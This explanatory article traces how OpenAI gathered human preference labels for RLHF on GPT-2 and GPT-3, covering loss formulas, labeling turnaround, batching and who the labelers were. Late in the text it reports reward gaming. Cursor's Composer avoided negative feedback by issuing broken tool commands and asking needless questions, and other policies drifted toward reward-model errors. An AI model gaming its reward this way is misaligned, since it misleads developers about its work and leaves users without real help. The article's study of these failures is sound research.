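# Human preference labels for early GPT models: who made them, how fast, and whose values they carry

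## What preference labels are and how they train a model

A preference label records one person's choice among outputs that a language model wrote for the same prompt. Developers collect thousands of these labels and use them to tune the model toward outputs that people would choose, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a score, and training shifts the model toward outputs that score higher. In RLHF, the scores come from a second network, the reward model, which developers train on the labels until it can predict which output people would prefer. The people who choose are called labelers, and they are usually freelancers or contractors. The language model being tuned is called the policy.

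OpenAI published a run of such projects between 2019 and 2022, on its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### One label, start to finish

This work began with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. One task was to continue a passage of fiction in a happy tone. In a sample passage, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. GPT-2 wrote four continuations of each passage, each up to 24 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). A labeler read the passage and all four continuations, then picked the most "positive and happy" one. Offering four options let the labeler make several comparisons after reading the passage once.

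OpenAI received each label as a single digit from 0 to 3, which identified the chosen answer. The digit didn't include the labeler's reason, how close the choice was, or how the other three answers ranked. It also didn't show that the chosen answer was good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown with it, and all of the answers may be wrong.

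OpenAI then trained the reward model on about 5,000 of these choices. The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score of a continuation given its passage. The policy then generated about two million continuations, the reward model scored each one, and a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the policy to raise the scores. There were about 400 machine scores for every human choice, so training can reinforce a habit that labelers share many times over. Someone smiles in all three of the tuned model's sample continuations of the police-station passage. Labelers preferred the tuned model to the original on 88% of passages.

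### Why people compared outputs

Nobody can write a formula for "happy" or for "a good summary", and the formulas that researchers used as substitutes did badly. Summaries were usually scored with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE scores with labelers' choices between two summaries. The scores matched the labelers' choices about 57% of the time for summaries from a model trained only on human-written examples, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from a model tuned on human feedback. For happy continuations, Ziegler and colleagues tested a classifier trained on Amazon reviews as a substitute for human choices. Labelers preferred the model tuned on human choices to the one tuned on the classifier in 77% of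 passages.

The method came from work on simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained software agents to run, balance and play Atari games without access to the game's or simulator's score. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and pressed an arrow key to choose left, right, a tie or "can't tell". The researchers chose comparisons over ratings because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. On the robot tasks, a network that predicted comparisons also worked much better than one that predicted scores, but on the Atari games neither was consistently better.

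Contractors did most of this labeling. They signed up for slots in a spreadsheet and worked from a one- or two-sentence description of each task and a short guide to good and bad behavior. Those labeling Atari games first had to play the game for five minutes. Each comparison took them 3 to 5 seconds on average, so an experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For two of the robot tasks, an author supplied the labels because time was short. The authors also supplied all the labels for new behaviors that had no built-in score, such as a hopping robot's backflips, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. The paper's most striking demonstrations therefore rely on the judgment of people who designed the method, which makes them weaker evidence about what outside labelers can teach.

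Robots trained on 700 of the contractors' comparisons still performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. On most Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of simulated, error-free ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as a simulated set that had 40% fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the human labels fell short because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another within a run, and supplied labels at an uneven pace. One robot's learning curve is jagged because a single contractor departed from the usual schedule.

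### From choices to scores

Write *x* for the prompt, *y*₀ to *y*₃ for the four outputs, *b* for the number of the one the labeler chose, and *r*(*x*, *y*) for the reward model's score. To turn four scores into four probabilities, raise *e* to the power of each score and divide by the sum. The loss, which training tries to make small, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the chosen output received, averaged over the dataset *S* of labels:

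$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y_i\},b)\sim S}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

Ziegler and colleagues printed this formula without its minus sign. Minimizing the printed version would train a reward model to give chosen outputs low scores.

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen output a score of 1 and the other three a score of 0. The chosen output's probability is then *e*/(*e* + 3), or about 0.48, and the loss is about 0.74. If the labeler had picked one of the other outputs, its probability would have been about 0.17 and the loss about 1.74. A reward model that scores all four outputs equally gives each a probability of 0.25, for a loss of about 1.39, which training has to improve on.

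For a choice between two outputs the same formula shrinks to a function of the gap between their scores. With *y*_w for the winner, *y*_l for the loser and *D* for the dataset of pairs:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the winner's score is 1 point higher, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers it is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Statisticians call this way of turning score differences into probabilities the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues compared it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who wins. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and developers fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries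 averaged 0.

Rankings can also be split into pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labelers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data: it fitted the training labels but became worse at predicting new ones. Treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training item, and averaging their losses, prevented the overfitting.

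### What the KL penalty does

If the policy chased the reward model's score alone, it would drift toward odd text that happens to score well. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty, and the policy trains on the reduced reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the tuned policy writes output *y*, ρ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the original model would write it, and β scales the deduction from the reward. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The deduction grows as the policy becomes more likely than the original model to write a given output. If the policy is 100 times as likely as the original model to write a summary, the logarithm is 4.6. With the β of 0.1 that Ziegler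 and colleagues used for news articles, the deduction is 0.46, on a scale where rewards for the original model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1.

The penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied and close to the kind of text labelers compared, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style tasks, labelers judged only the tone, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, their model produced strings of repeated words with "easily" and "instantly" scattered through them. Stiennon and colleagues gradually weakened the penalty and had labelers judge the resulting summaries. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while the predicted scores kept rising. When the penalty was weakest, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

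OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that showed the separate effects of the reward and the penalty. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish. But it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training still kept the model's output close to natural English while pushing it toward the worst possible scores. Because the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned overnight to write nothing else.

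### Who does what, and the measures they use

Three parties help make a preference label. The developer writes the instructions, generates the outputs and trains the model on the labelers' choices. The vendor recruits labelers, sends them the items and filters out poor work. The labeler chooses among the outputs. In 2019, OpenAI's vendor was Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Fortune reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startups Meta deal* (2025) that by June 2025 OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale. A spokesperson said that OpenAI needed more data expertise than Scale could provide.

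Labeling speed can be measured in three ways. Turnaround time, or latency, is the time between sending an item out and receiving its label. Time per judgment is how long one labeler spends on one item. Throughput is the number of labels that come back per hour. Scale AI's *How to label 1M data points week*, the vendor's account of the 2019 job, reports that OpenAI required a turnaround under 30 minutes and a throughput of about 5,000 labels an hour, because the policy was training while the labelers worked. These requirements don't determine the time per judgment. If a labeler takes one minute, an item can wait nearly 29 minutes in a queue and still arrive on time, and the vendor needs about 83 people labeling at once to return 5,000 labels an hour. A minute is not long for the summaries, however, because the source text ran to 500 tokens and each of the four summaries to 75. A labeler who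 read everything could face some 600 words per choice.

The agreement rate is how often two people make the same choice on the same item. It is hard to interpret without accounting for chance, because two people guessing at random agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two. OpenAI's own researchers agreed on about 60% of four-way choices in the 2019 project and on 73% of two-way choices in the 2020 one. Both rates are a little under halfway between random guessing and perfect agreement.

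Developers also differ in when they collect labels. In offline collection, labelers judge only outputs of the original model and finish before tuning starts. In online collection, they keep judging outputs of the current policy as it trains. In batched collection, labelers judge a large set of outputs, the developer retrains, and the newer policy produces the next set of outputs. These terms are not used consistently, and Stiennon and colleagues called their alternating batches "offline". Timing matters because a policy in training starts to produce outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

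### The projects, 2019 to 2022

- **2019, GPT-2 tuning:** Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 four-way labels for each style task and 60,000 for summaries, where the model learned mostly to copy sentences from its source.
- **2020, summarization:** Stiennon and colleagues moved to two-way comparisons in large batches, on GPT-3-style models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and released 64,832 comparisons.
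- **2021, WebGPT:** Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, collected about 21,500 comparisons of answers that GPT-3 had researched with a text-based web browser, and got their best results by letting the reward model pick the best of 64 answers, with no reinforcement learning at all.
- **2022, InstructGPT:** Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from single tasks to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's models, with ranked outputs for 33,000 training prompts.

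Developers still buy human preference data. Lambert describes vendors that now deliver it in weekly batches, under contracts that may run for six weeks. Many teams supplement or replace this data with judgments by other AI models, and the leading developers do not disclose the proportions. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

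## Setting the turnaround time: labels during training or in batches

A developer who orders preference labels has to tell the vendor how soon to return each one. Labels on the original model's outputs can take weeks, because that model doesn't change. Labels on the outputs of a policy in training have to arrive quickly, because they lose value as the policy changes. In 2019 OpenAI wanted labels on the policy's latest outputs, which led to the 30-minute limit.

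### Why OpenAI wanted labels during training

A reward model learns from the outputs that labelers compared. When tuning begins, the policy is identical to the original model, so the reward model scores text like its training data. Training then moves the policy toward whatever scores well, and its text becomes less and less like that data. The reward model's mistakes on this new text do more harm than random errors would, because training steers the policy toward any output that the reward model overrates.

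Suppose GPT-2's original summaries never contain an invented quotation. Labelers then never reject one, so the reward model isn't trained to give one a low score. If the policy starts inventing quotations and they happen to score well, training will make them common, and the old labels can't correct this. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can drift from the original model, but keeping it very close also limits how much it can improve.

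Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected labels online and kept retraining the reward model on them.

### The loop

The system needed a rule for how many labels it should have at each point in training. Write *n* for the number of training episodes so far, where an episode is one prompt and one output from the policy. *N*_π is the total number of episodes, two million. *N*_r⁰ is the number of labels collected before training starts, and *N*_r is the total number of labels. The number required before episode *n* is:

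$$l(n) = N_r^0 + (N_r - N_r^0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

Because of the squared term, the schedule requires most of the labels early. The table below shows the calculated schedule for a run with 60,000 labels in total, assuming 10,000 are collected before training starts.

| Share of training completed | Labels required | New labels since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
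| 0% | 10,000 | – |
| 25% | 31,875 | 21,875 |
| 50% | 47,500 | 15,625 |
| 75% | 56,875 | 9,375 |
| 100% | 60,000 | 3,125 |

If the system had fewer than *l*(*n*) labels when it reached episode *n*, training paused until more arrived. To keep at least 1,000 queries outstanding at any time, the system sent the labelers another batch whenever its total requests fell below *l*(*n*) + 1,000.

The system trained the reward model once before the first episode and 19 more times at evenly spaced label counts. In the example, that means retraining about every 2,500 labels, starting after roughly 50,000 of the two million episodes. Each retraining started from the original GPT-2 with a random final layer and went once through all the labels collected so far.

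To measure progress, some items contained two outputs from the original model and two from the current policy. The labelers' choices gave a running estimate of how often they preferred the policy's outputs, and the system also added these labels to the reward model's training data. It sent 5% of items to five different labelers to measure agreement, so 60,000 labels works out to about 50,000 different items.

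### What 30 minutes means in items and people

Scale AI describes 30 minutes as the maximum wait for a label, while OpenAI describes about 30 minutes as typical. To meet that limit at about 5,000 labels an hour, Scale AI had to cut its turnaround from days to minutes and return each label after only one person had answered, which ruled out its usual checks.

The rest of this passage is arithmetic on those figures. The number of outstanding queries equals throughput multiplied by turnaround time (Little's law). At 5,000 labels an hour and a 30-minute turnaround, 2,500 queries are outstanding at any moment. OpenAI's minimum of 1,000 outstanding queries would support that rate only if labels came back in 12 minutes. With a 30-minute turnaround, it would yield 2,000 labels an hour.

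If we assume each judgment takes 30 seconds, about 42 people must be working at any moment. They are judging 42 of the 2,500 items while the rest wait. The buyer can therefore get labels faster by shortening the queue, without asking anyone to judge faster. Getting a second opinion on every item means paying about 84 people at a time, and the second review adds to the turnaround time.

The limit also fits the retraining schedule. At 5,000 labels an hour, the 2,500 labels between retrainings take half an hour to collect. With a two-day turnaround, maintaining that rate would require 240,000 items in progress, four times the entire label budget. Every request would have gone out before the first labels came back, so the collection would effectively have been offline.

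Training stopped when labels ran short, and labelers had nothing to do when OpenAI's system was slow to send more items. At one point Scale AI gave its idle workers copies of old projects to keep them "warmed up". The 50,000 labels collected during training in the example would take 10 hours at the full rate, but Scale AI says the process repeated over a few days. The hourly figure was probably a rate Scale AI had to be able to reach, not one it sustained throughout a run.

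### What online collection gained

Online collection made no detectable difference on the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues tuned one model on 5,000 offline labels and another on 5,000 online labels, then had three labelers vote on which model better continued each of 1,024 book excerpts. For happy continuations, each model won 50% of the excerpts. For vividly descriptive continuations, the online model won 52% to 48%, but the sampling error alone works out to about 1.6 percentage points for that many excerpts.

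The researchers suggest that the style tasks may have needed very little data, since earlier work showed that language models can learn to classify sentiment from a few labeled examples. They also adjusted the KL penalty on these tasks to keep the policy at a chosen distance from the original model, which limited how unfamiliar its outputs could become.

The summaries gave a different result. With 60,000 labels each, the online model beat the offline model on 65% of news articles and 64% of Reddit posts, according to the paper's table of human evaluations. Ziegler and colleagues give the Reddit figure as 71% in the introduction and don't explain the difference. For the happy-continuation model against the original, the introduction has 86% and a table has 88%, so some of the introduction's figures may come from an earlier evaluation. The table is the better source because it comes with the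 number of items and the voting procedure.

The online model also scored higher on ROUGE, which measures word overlap, averaging 28.7 on news articles against 25.6 for the offline model. On Reddit posts the scores were almost equal, at 11.2 and 11.1. In a footnote, Ziegler and colleagues warn that the gap on news articles may be largely noise, because results vary considerably between training runs and repeating runs with human labelers is expensive.

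That warning applies to the human votes too. On Reddit posts, the online model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Since doubling the labels can appear to make a model that much worse, the 64% win for online collection could partly reflect a lucky run. The similar result on news articles makes pure luck less likely. But the judges came from the same Scale workforce that had supplied the training labels, and the researchers call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because a model can win by fitting the labelers' habits. For example, the labelers liked the copying that the summarizer had learned, although its designers disliked it.

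The comparison also doesn't measure the main drawback of working fast, which is weaker quality control. Because OpenAI expected online collection to be crucial, it gathered the offline labels under the same fast turnaround. Both models therefore learned from hurriedly checked labels, and only the freshness of the outputs differed. Ziegler and colleagues did not test the choice a buyer usually faces, between fresh labels with light checking and older labels with thorough checking.

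### Three complaints and the case for batches

The researchers' first complaint was that data gathering, reward-model training and policy training all ran as one distributed software system, so a bug in any part broke the whole run. The code OpenAI released supports only the offline case.

They also found it hard to experiment, because they couldn't repeatedly change and test the reward model to improve it while a policy was learning from it. To find a fault, they often switched to offline training, launched the reward model on its own, fixed the problem and switched back.

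The third complaint was about quality control. By the time Scale AI identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues often noticed drops in data quality only after a run had finished, sometimes long after. They concluded that data quality was the limiting factor in their experiments and that online collection had made it worse.

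"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" proposed batched collection as a middle ground. The developer would train the reward model on one batch, freeze it while tuning the policy, and then collect the next batch.

Labels collected in batches still follow the policy as it changes, but in a few large steps. A batch can take days, which gives the vendor time to check answers and replace bad ones before the developer uses them. The developer can also work on the reward model separately. Human labels are expensive, so there are few of them, and retraining the reward model from scratch on all of them adds little cost.

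Batches also give the developer time to choose which items are worth labeling. Methods for this, called active learning, already existed. Some pick the items a model is least certain about, and others pick those least like the items already labeled. Ziegler and colleagues also cite a 2016 dialogue project in which online and batched training performed similarly in simulation.

OpenAI followed the plan in its next summarization project. Stiennon and colleagues trained their first reward model on 10,790 comparisons, all involving summaries by an early supervised model. For the second, they added comparisons that included outputs from newer models. They also added 1,426 comparisons between a human-written summary and the one that the first reward model had scored highest out of eight. These last comparisons address the problem that motivated online collection, because labelers judged the outputs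 that the reward model scored highest.

In practice, Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic rule for choosing which policies to sample from and went with what seemed best at the time. They also began supervising their labelers much more closely in the same project, so we can't tell from its better results how much batching contributed by itself.

### The night the reward changed sign

A rewrite of the code introduced the bug that reversed the reward and so taught OpenAI's model to write sexually explicit text. The researchers slept while the model trained and discovered the problem only after training finished.

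As a remedy, Ziegler and colleagues suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a training run, just as workers in Toyota's factories can pull an Andon cord to stop the assembly line when they see a fault. Their labeling interface offered no such option. A labeler who received four explicit continuations could only return a digit from 0 to 3, and the reward model would have treated that digit like any other preference.

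A stop button for labelers works only if they see the policy's outputs during training. In online collection they see current outputs all the time, so someone would probably notice a problem within the hour. In batched collection, the policy trains against a frozen reward model, and no labeler sees the results until the next batch. A developer who moves to batches needs another way to catch problems, such as a person who reads samples at fixed points in the run or an automatic test that halts it.

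### How fresh the data has to be

Most human preference data now comes in batches. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models among the systems whose developers alternated between collecting labels and retraining. Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2.

Developers often say they want "on-policy" data, which in reinforcement learning means data from the exact version of the policy about to be updated. Lambert explains that for preference data, the term usually means only that the outputs came from the current family of models. Buyers also have to book labelers for popular subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. If the developer's training system isn't ready when the data arrives, the data goes stale. In the last weeks of a contract, teams new to the process can still be paying for labels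 on the outputs of a model they don't trust.

Two recent experiments, both using machines as judges, measured how much it matters that the answers come from a recent version of the model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. For open-ended requests, an existing reward model scored several answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a pair. The researchers varied how many training steps they ran before switching to the latest version of the model to write the answers.

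Refreshing the answers periodically during training worked about as well as refreshing them at every step, and both worked better than training only on answers from the starting model. On AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model compares answers to everyday requests, the starting model had a win rate of 27.3%. Training only on pairs of its answers raised this to 53.2%, refreshing the answers every 10 steps raised it to 81.6%, and refreshing them at every step raised it to 83.1%. On 500 math problems, with answers checked by a program, the scores were 53.7% without refreshing, 58.9% with refreshing every 100 steps, and 58.7% with refreshing at every step. On everyday requests, training with a refresh every 100 steps was too unstable to use.

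OpenAI's loop also used some old samples. At the start of the example run, the schedule requires one label for every 20 episodes. If the supply of labels sets the pace, the policy goes through 50,000 episodes during a half-hour wait, or about 100 of its 512-episode training batches (arithmetic). The comparison with Lanchantin and colleagues is loose because they kept the judge fixed and let the policy's training answers grow old. In OpenAI's loop, the policy always trained on its own new outputs, and the reward model learned from older ones.

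Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested the reward model's side of the problem. They tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind under several schedules for collecting choices between two answers:

- **Offline:** the original model wrote all the answers.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 choices (400 batches of 64), the researchers trained a new reward model and policy on everything so far, and the new policy wrote the next answers.
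- **Online:** both the reward model and the policy changed slightly after every 64 choices.
- **Online with exploration:** the system also looked for the pair of answers whose comparison would teach it most.

For the exploration, they attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which separately predicted which answer labelers would prefer. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and labelers were given the pair on which the 100 predictions varied most. In one example, this method skipped "Positive." versus "Positive sentiment." and chose "positive" versus "Neutral."

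Every alternative did much better than offline collection. The version with exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at one million choices, but they get this figure by extending fitted curves well beyond their data.

In earlier versions of online training, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. The training signal for an answer was its predicted chance of beating the other answer, minus one half, so an answer more likely to lose than win received a negative signal. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse.

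A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, rather than people, supplied every choice and also judged the final models. Its standards stayed the same throughout, and there was no labeling queue to delay its answers. The schedule would be hard to follow with human labelers, because collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and each round has to finish before the next can begin. The waiting alone would take six and a half days at 30 minutes a round, or more than ten months at one day a round.

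The periodic schedule suits human labelers much better. At 5,000 labels an hour, each round of 25,600 would take about five hours to label, and adding a day of checking to each round would lengthen a run of 200,000 labels by about a week. For a buyer of human data, the evidence favors several rounds over one, with each round long enough to check the labels. A 30-minute turnaround makes sense only if the developer will retrain within the hour.

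Some developers still work offline to avoid the cost of generating fresh outputs throughout training. *OffSeeker* (2026), for example, describes training research agents, whose outputs are long sequences of actions, on about 21,000 preference pairs prepared in advance. To make the pairs, the developers had an earlier version of the agent attempt each task several times, then paired the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest.

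### Faster judges: AI models and users

OpenAI designed its loop around the wait for human labels. An AI judge removes that wait by scoring each answer as soon as the policy produces it, so the developer can get fresh data without hiring dozens of people to stand by.

A reward model that scores answers instantly can still make consistent errors. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, the reward model tended to score long answers higher, and the policy's answers grew longer as online training went on. The researchers adjusted for length when they chose which version of the model to keep. Training on everyday requests alone also reduced the model's score on the 500 math problems from 47.4% to 35.0%. Fresh human labels failed to prevent the same kinds of problems in 2019, when the reward model learned its labelers' preference for copied text.

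Users are another fast source of labels. In some chat products, users see two answers and can pick the better one, and image generators such as Midjourney record which of several pictures a user selects. Lambert notes that image companies use these selections to tune their models.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, went further with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion a user accepts or rejects becomes training data. The company releases new versions throughout the day so that the feedback applies to a recent model. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* puts each training loop at 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Plushcap's *September 2025 Summaries* (2025), the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

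In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. The company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts them into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release, all in about five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, one version made modest gains, with its edits staying in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages falling by 3.13%.

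This feedback is much cheaper than paid labels, but it measures something different. Users accept suggestions without comparing them with alternatives, and may reject one because they were about to type something else. Unlike paid labelers, they also can't be given instructions about what to reward. According to the daily.dev summary, Composer learned to exploit the signal by issuing broken tool commands, which let it avoid negative rewards, and by asking unnecessary questions to put off edits. With a five-hour cycle, Cursor can correct such habits the same day, but only if its tests detect them before the next version goes out.

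## Choosing who labels

A developer who pays for labels can choose who makes them, unlike a company that learns from its users' clicks. In 2019 OpenAI left most of that choice to Scale AI. In the next three projects, OpenAI's own researchers recruited candidates, partly through the freelance marketplace Upwork, and tested them.

| Project | Source of labelers | Number | Selection | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
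| 2019, GPT-2 tuning | Scale AI | A few trusted labelers and a large pool of freelancers | Freelancers had to do well on test items | Not reported |
| 2020, summarization | Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge | 21 answered a survey | Paid training, then a threshold for speed and agreement with the researchers | Hourly |
| 2021, WebGPT | Upwork, Surge AI | 56 | Paid trial, with work checked by hand | Hourly |
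| 2022, InstructGPT | Upwork, Scale AI | About 40 | Three tests and a self-assessment | 17 of 19 surveyed thought it fair |

### From a vendor's pool to a hand-picked team

For the 2019 project, Scale AI first taught the task to a small number of labelers it already trusted. OpenAI supplied written instructions and about 100 comparisons made by its researchers. When several trusted labelers gave the same answer to an item, Scale AI could use it as a benchmark task with a known answer. Freelancers then labeled the training data with unmarked benchmark tasks mixed in, and Scale AI removed those who did badly on them. Ziegler and colleagues don't report how many freelancers took part, where they lived or what they earned.

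Finding good workers this way takes more work than the label count suggests, because candidates have to answer test items that never reach the training data, and the vendor throws away the work of those who fail. Ziegler and colleagues note that in a short training run this extra work can easily exceed the labeling the run needs. It was modest in their longer runs, and a vendor can reduce it per task by giving several tasks to the same proven workers.

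In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few labelers and discussed their disagreements with them. They then drafted instructions for a larger group, which they recruited through Upwork and the labeling services Scale AI and Lionbridge. The recruits went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and on some items they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers retained people who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers. They kept good labelers for the whole project and fired the weakest.

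These labelers earned an hourly wage. Paying them per comparison would have rewarded rushing. But a slow, careful person still might not have gotten the job because of the speed threshold.

Stricter selection doesn't always produce better data. After hiring, labelers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient people on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The team tried excluding the workers with lower agreement, but this didn't improve the reward model. Those workers had already passed the entry threshold, and excluding them also left less data to train on, so the result isn't evidence against testing candidates. It suggests only that a buyer gains little by discarding labels from people who have already met a reasonable standard.

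WebGPT's tasks were harder. Comparing two answers along with their references took about 10 minutes, and researching and writing a sample answer took about 15. Nakano and colleagues gave candidates a paid trial lasting a few hours and checked their work by hand. Because the tasks were difficult, the contractors were generally highly educated, usually with an undergraduate degree or higher. They were also paid by the hour. The project began with 10 people from Upwork, who supplied about 25% of the data. The rest came from 46 people at Surge AI, a data-labeling company that OpenAI brought in to expand the work.

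The five busiest of the 56 contractors produced about half the data, so the workforce was less broad than its headcount suggests. If each of those five supplied 10% and the other 51 split the rest evenly, the chance that two randomly drawn items came from the same person would be 5.5%, about the same as in a team of 18 people who all did equal amounts. Any less even split would be equivalent to a smaller team.

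WebGPT's 21,548 comparisons and 6,209 sample answers would have taken about 5,100 hours at the average time for each task. If the top five labelers did half of that work, each spent about 500 hours on it, or three months full-time, which is long enough for their habits to affect the data. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor what share of the labels each person supplied, as well as how many people worked on the project. The buyer can also cap each person's share, but will then get fewer labels from the people who know the task best.

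### Who answered the surveys

Labelers on two of the projects answered voluntary, anonymous surveys about themselves. Stiennon and colleagues published 21 responses, and Ouyang and colleagues published 19.

| | 2020, summarization | 2022, InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | American 45%, Filipino 30%; South African, Serbian, British, Turkish and Indian 5% each | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%; Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean 5% each |
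| Gender | Female 62%, male 38% | Male 50%, female 44%, nonbinary or other 6% |
| Ethnicity | White 43%, Southeast Asian 24%, Indigenous 10%, East Asian 5%, Middle Eastern 5%, Latinx 5%, not listed 10% | Southeast Asian 53%, White 32%, Latinx 16%, Black 11%, East Asian 5% |
| Age | 43% in their twenties, 33% aged 40 or over | 74% under 35, 16% aged 45 or over |
| Undergraduate degree or higher | About 85% | About 89% |

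InstructGPT's nationality percentages are less precise than they look. They fit a count of 18 people: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. About 22 members of the team are missing from that count, so the American share of the whole team could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the missing members were American, to 63%, if all of them were.

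Ouyang and colleagues describe their labelers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, but only 7 of the 18 respondents were American or Filipino by nationality. Their description leaves out Bangladeshis, who were tied for the largest national group. The ethnicity question may explain the discrepancy. Ten people chose "Southeast Asian", but the published options included no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi respondents may have picked the closest one.

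The surveys also count each person once, however many labels that person produced. If InstructGPT's labeling was divided as unevenly as WebGPT's, the mix of nationalities behind the labels could differ a lot from the mix in the table. A developer could fix this by linking survey answers to label counts, but then the survey would no longer be fully anonymous. A vendor could do the linking and report only totals.

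Satisfaction surveys have a similar gap. Of the 19 InstructGPT respondents, 17 agreed that their pay was fair, and the other two were neutral. Most of WebGPT's respondents also thought their pay was fair, but Nakano and colleagues surveyed only contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks. This excluded people who left during the trial or soon afterward, perhaps because of the pay.

### How OpenAI screened the InstructGPT labelers

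The InstructGPT labelers had to judge answers to a wide range of customers' requests, some on controversial or sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues used four criteria to look for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful text.

In the flagging test, candidates marked which prompts and outputs were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings. This included toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental and political text. The researchers had marked the same material and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.

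The ranking test was closer to the main job. Candidates ranked several outputs for a customer's prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own labels.

For the writing test, candidates answered a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the grades.

Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they were comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content in many areas, but it couldn't legally hire on demographic criteria, so it used this self-assessment instead.

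The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for writing. The researchers treated these cutoffs as guides. Because the self-assessment had no objective score, they made the final choice by judgment, using anonymized results.

The screening included a writing test because labelers wrote sample answers as well as comparing the model's outputs. OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on these answers before any reinforcement learning. Labelers also supplied 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in that training set, although many were variations on the same instruction.

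The 75% cutoff for ranking is demanding. In the 2020 project, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of two-way choices. The tasks were different, but candidates may have had to match the researchers about as often as the researchers matched each other.

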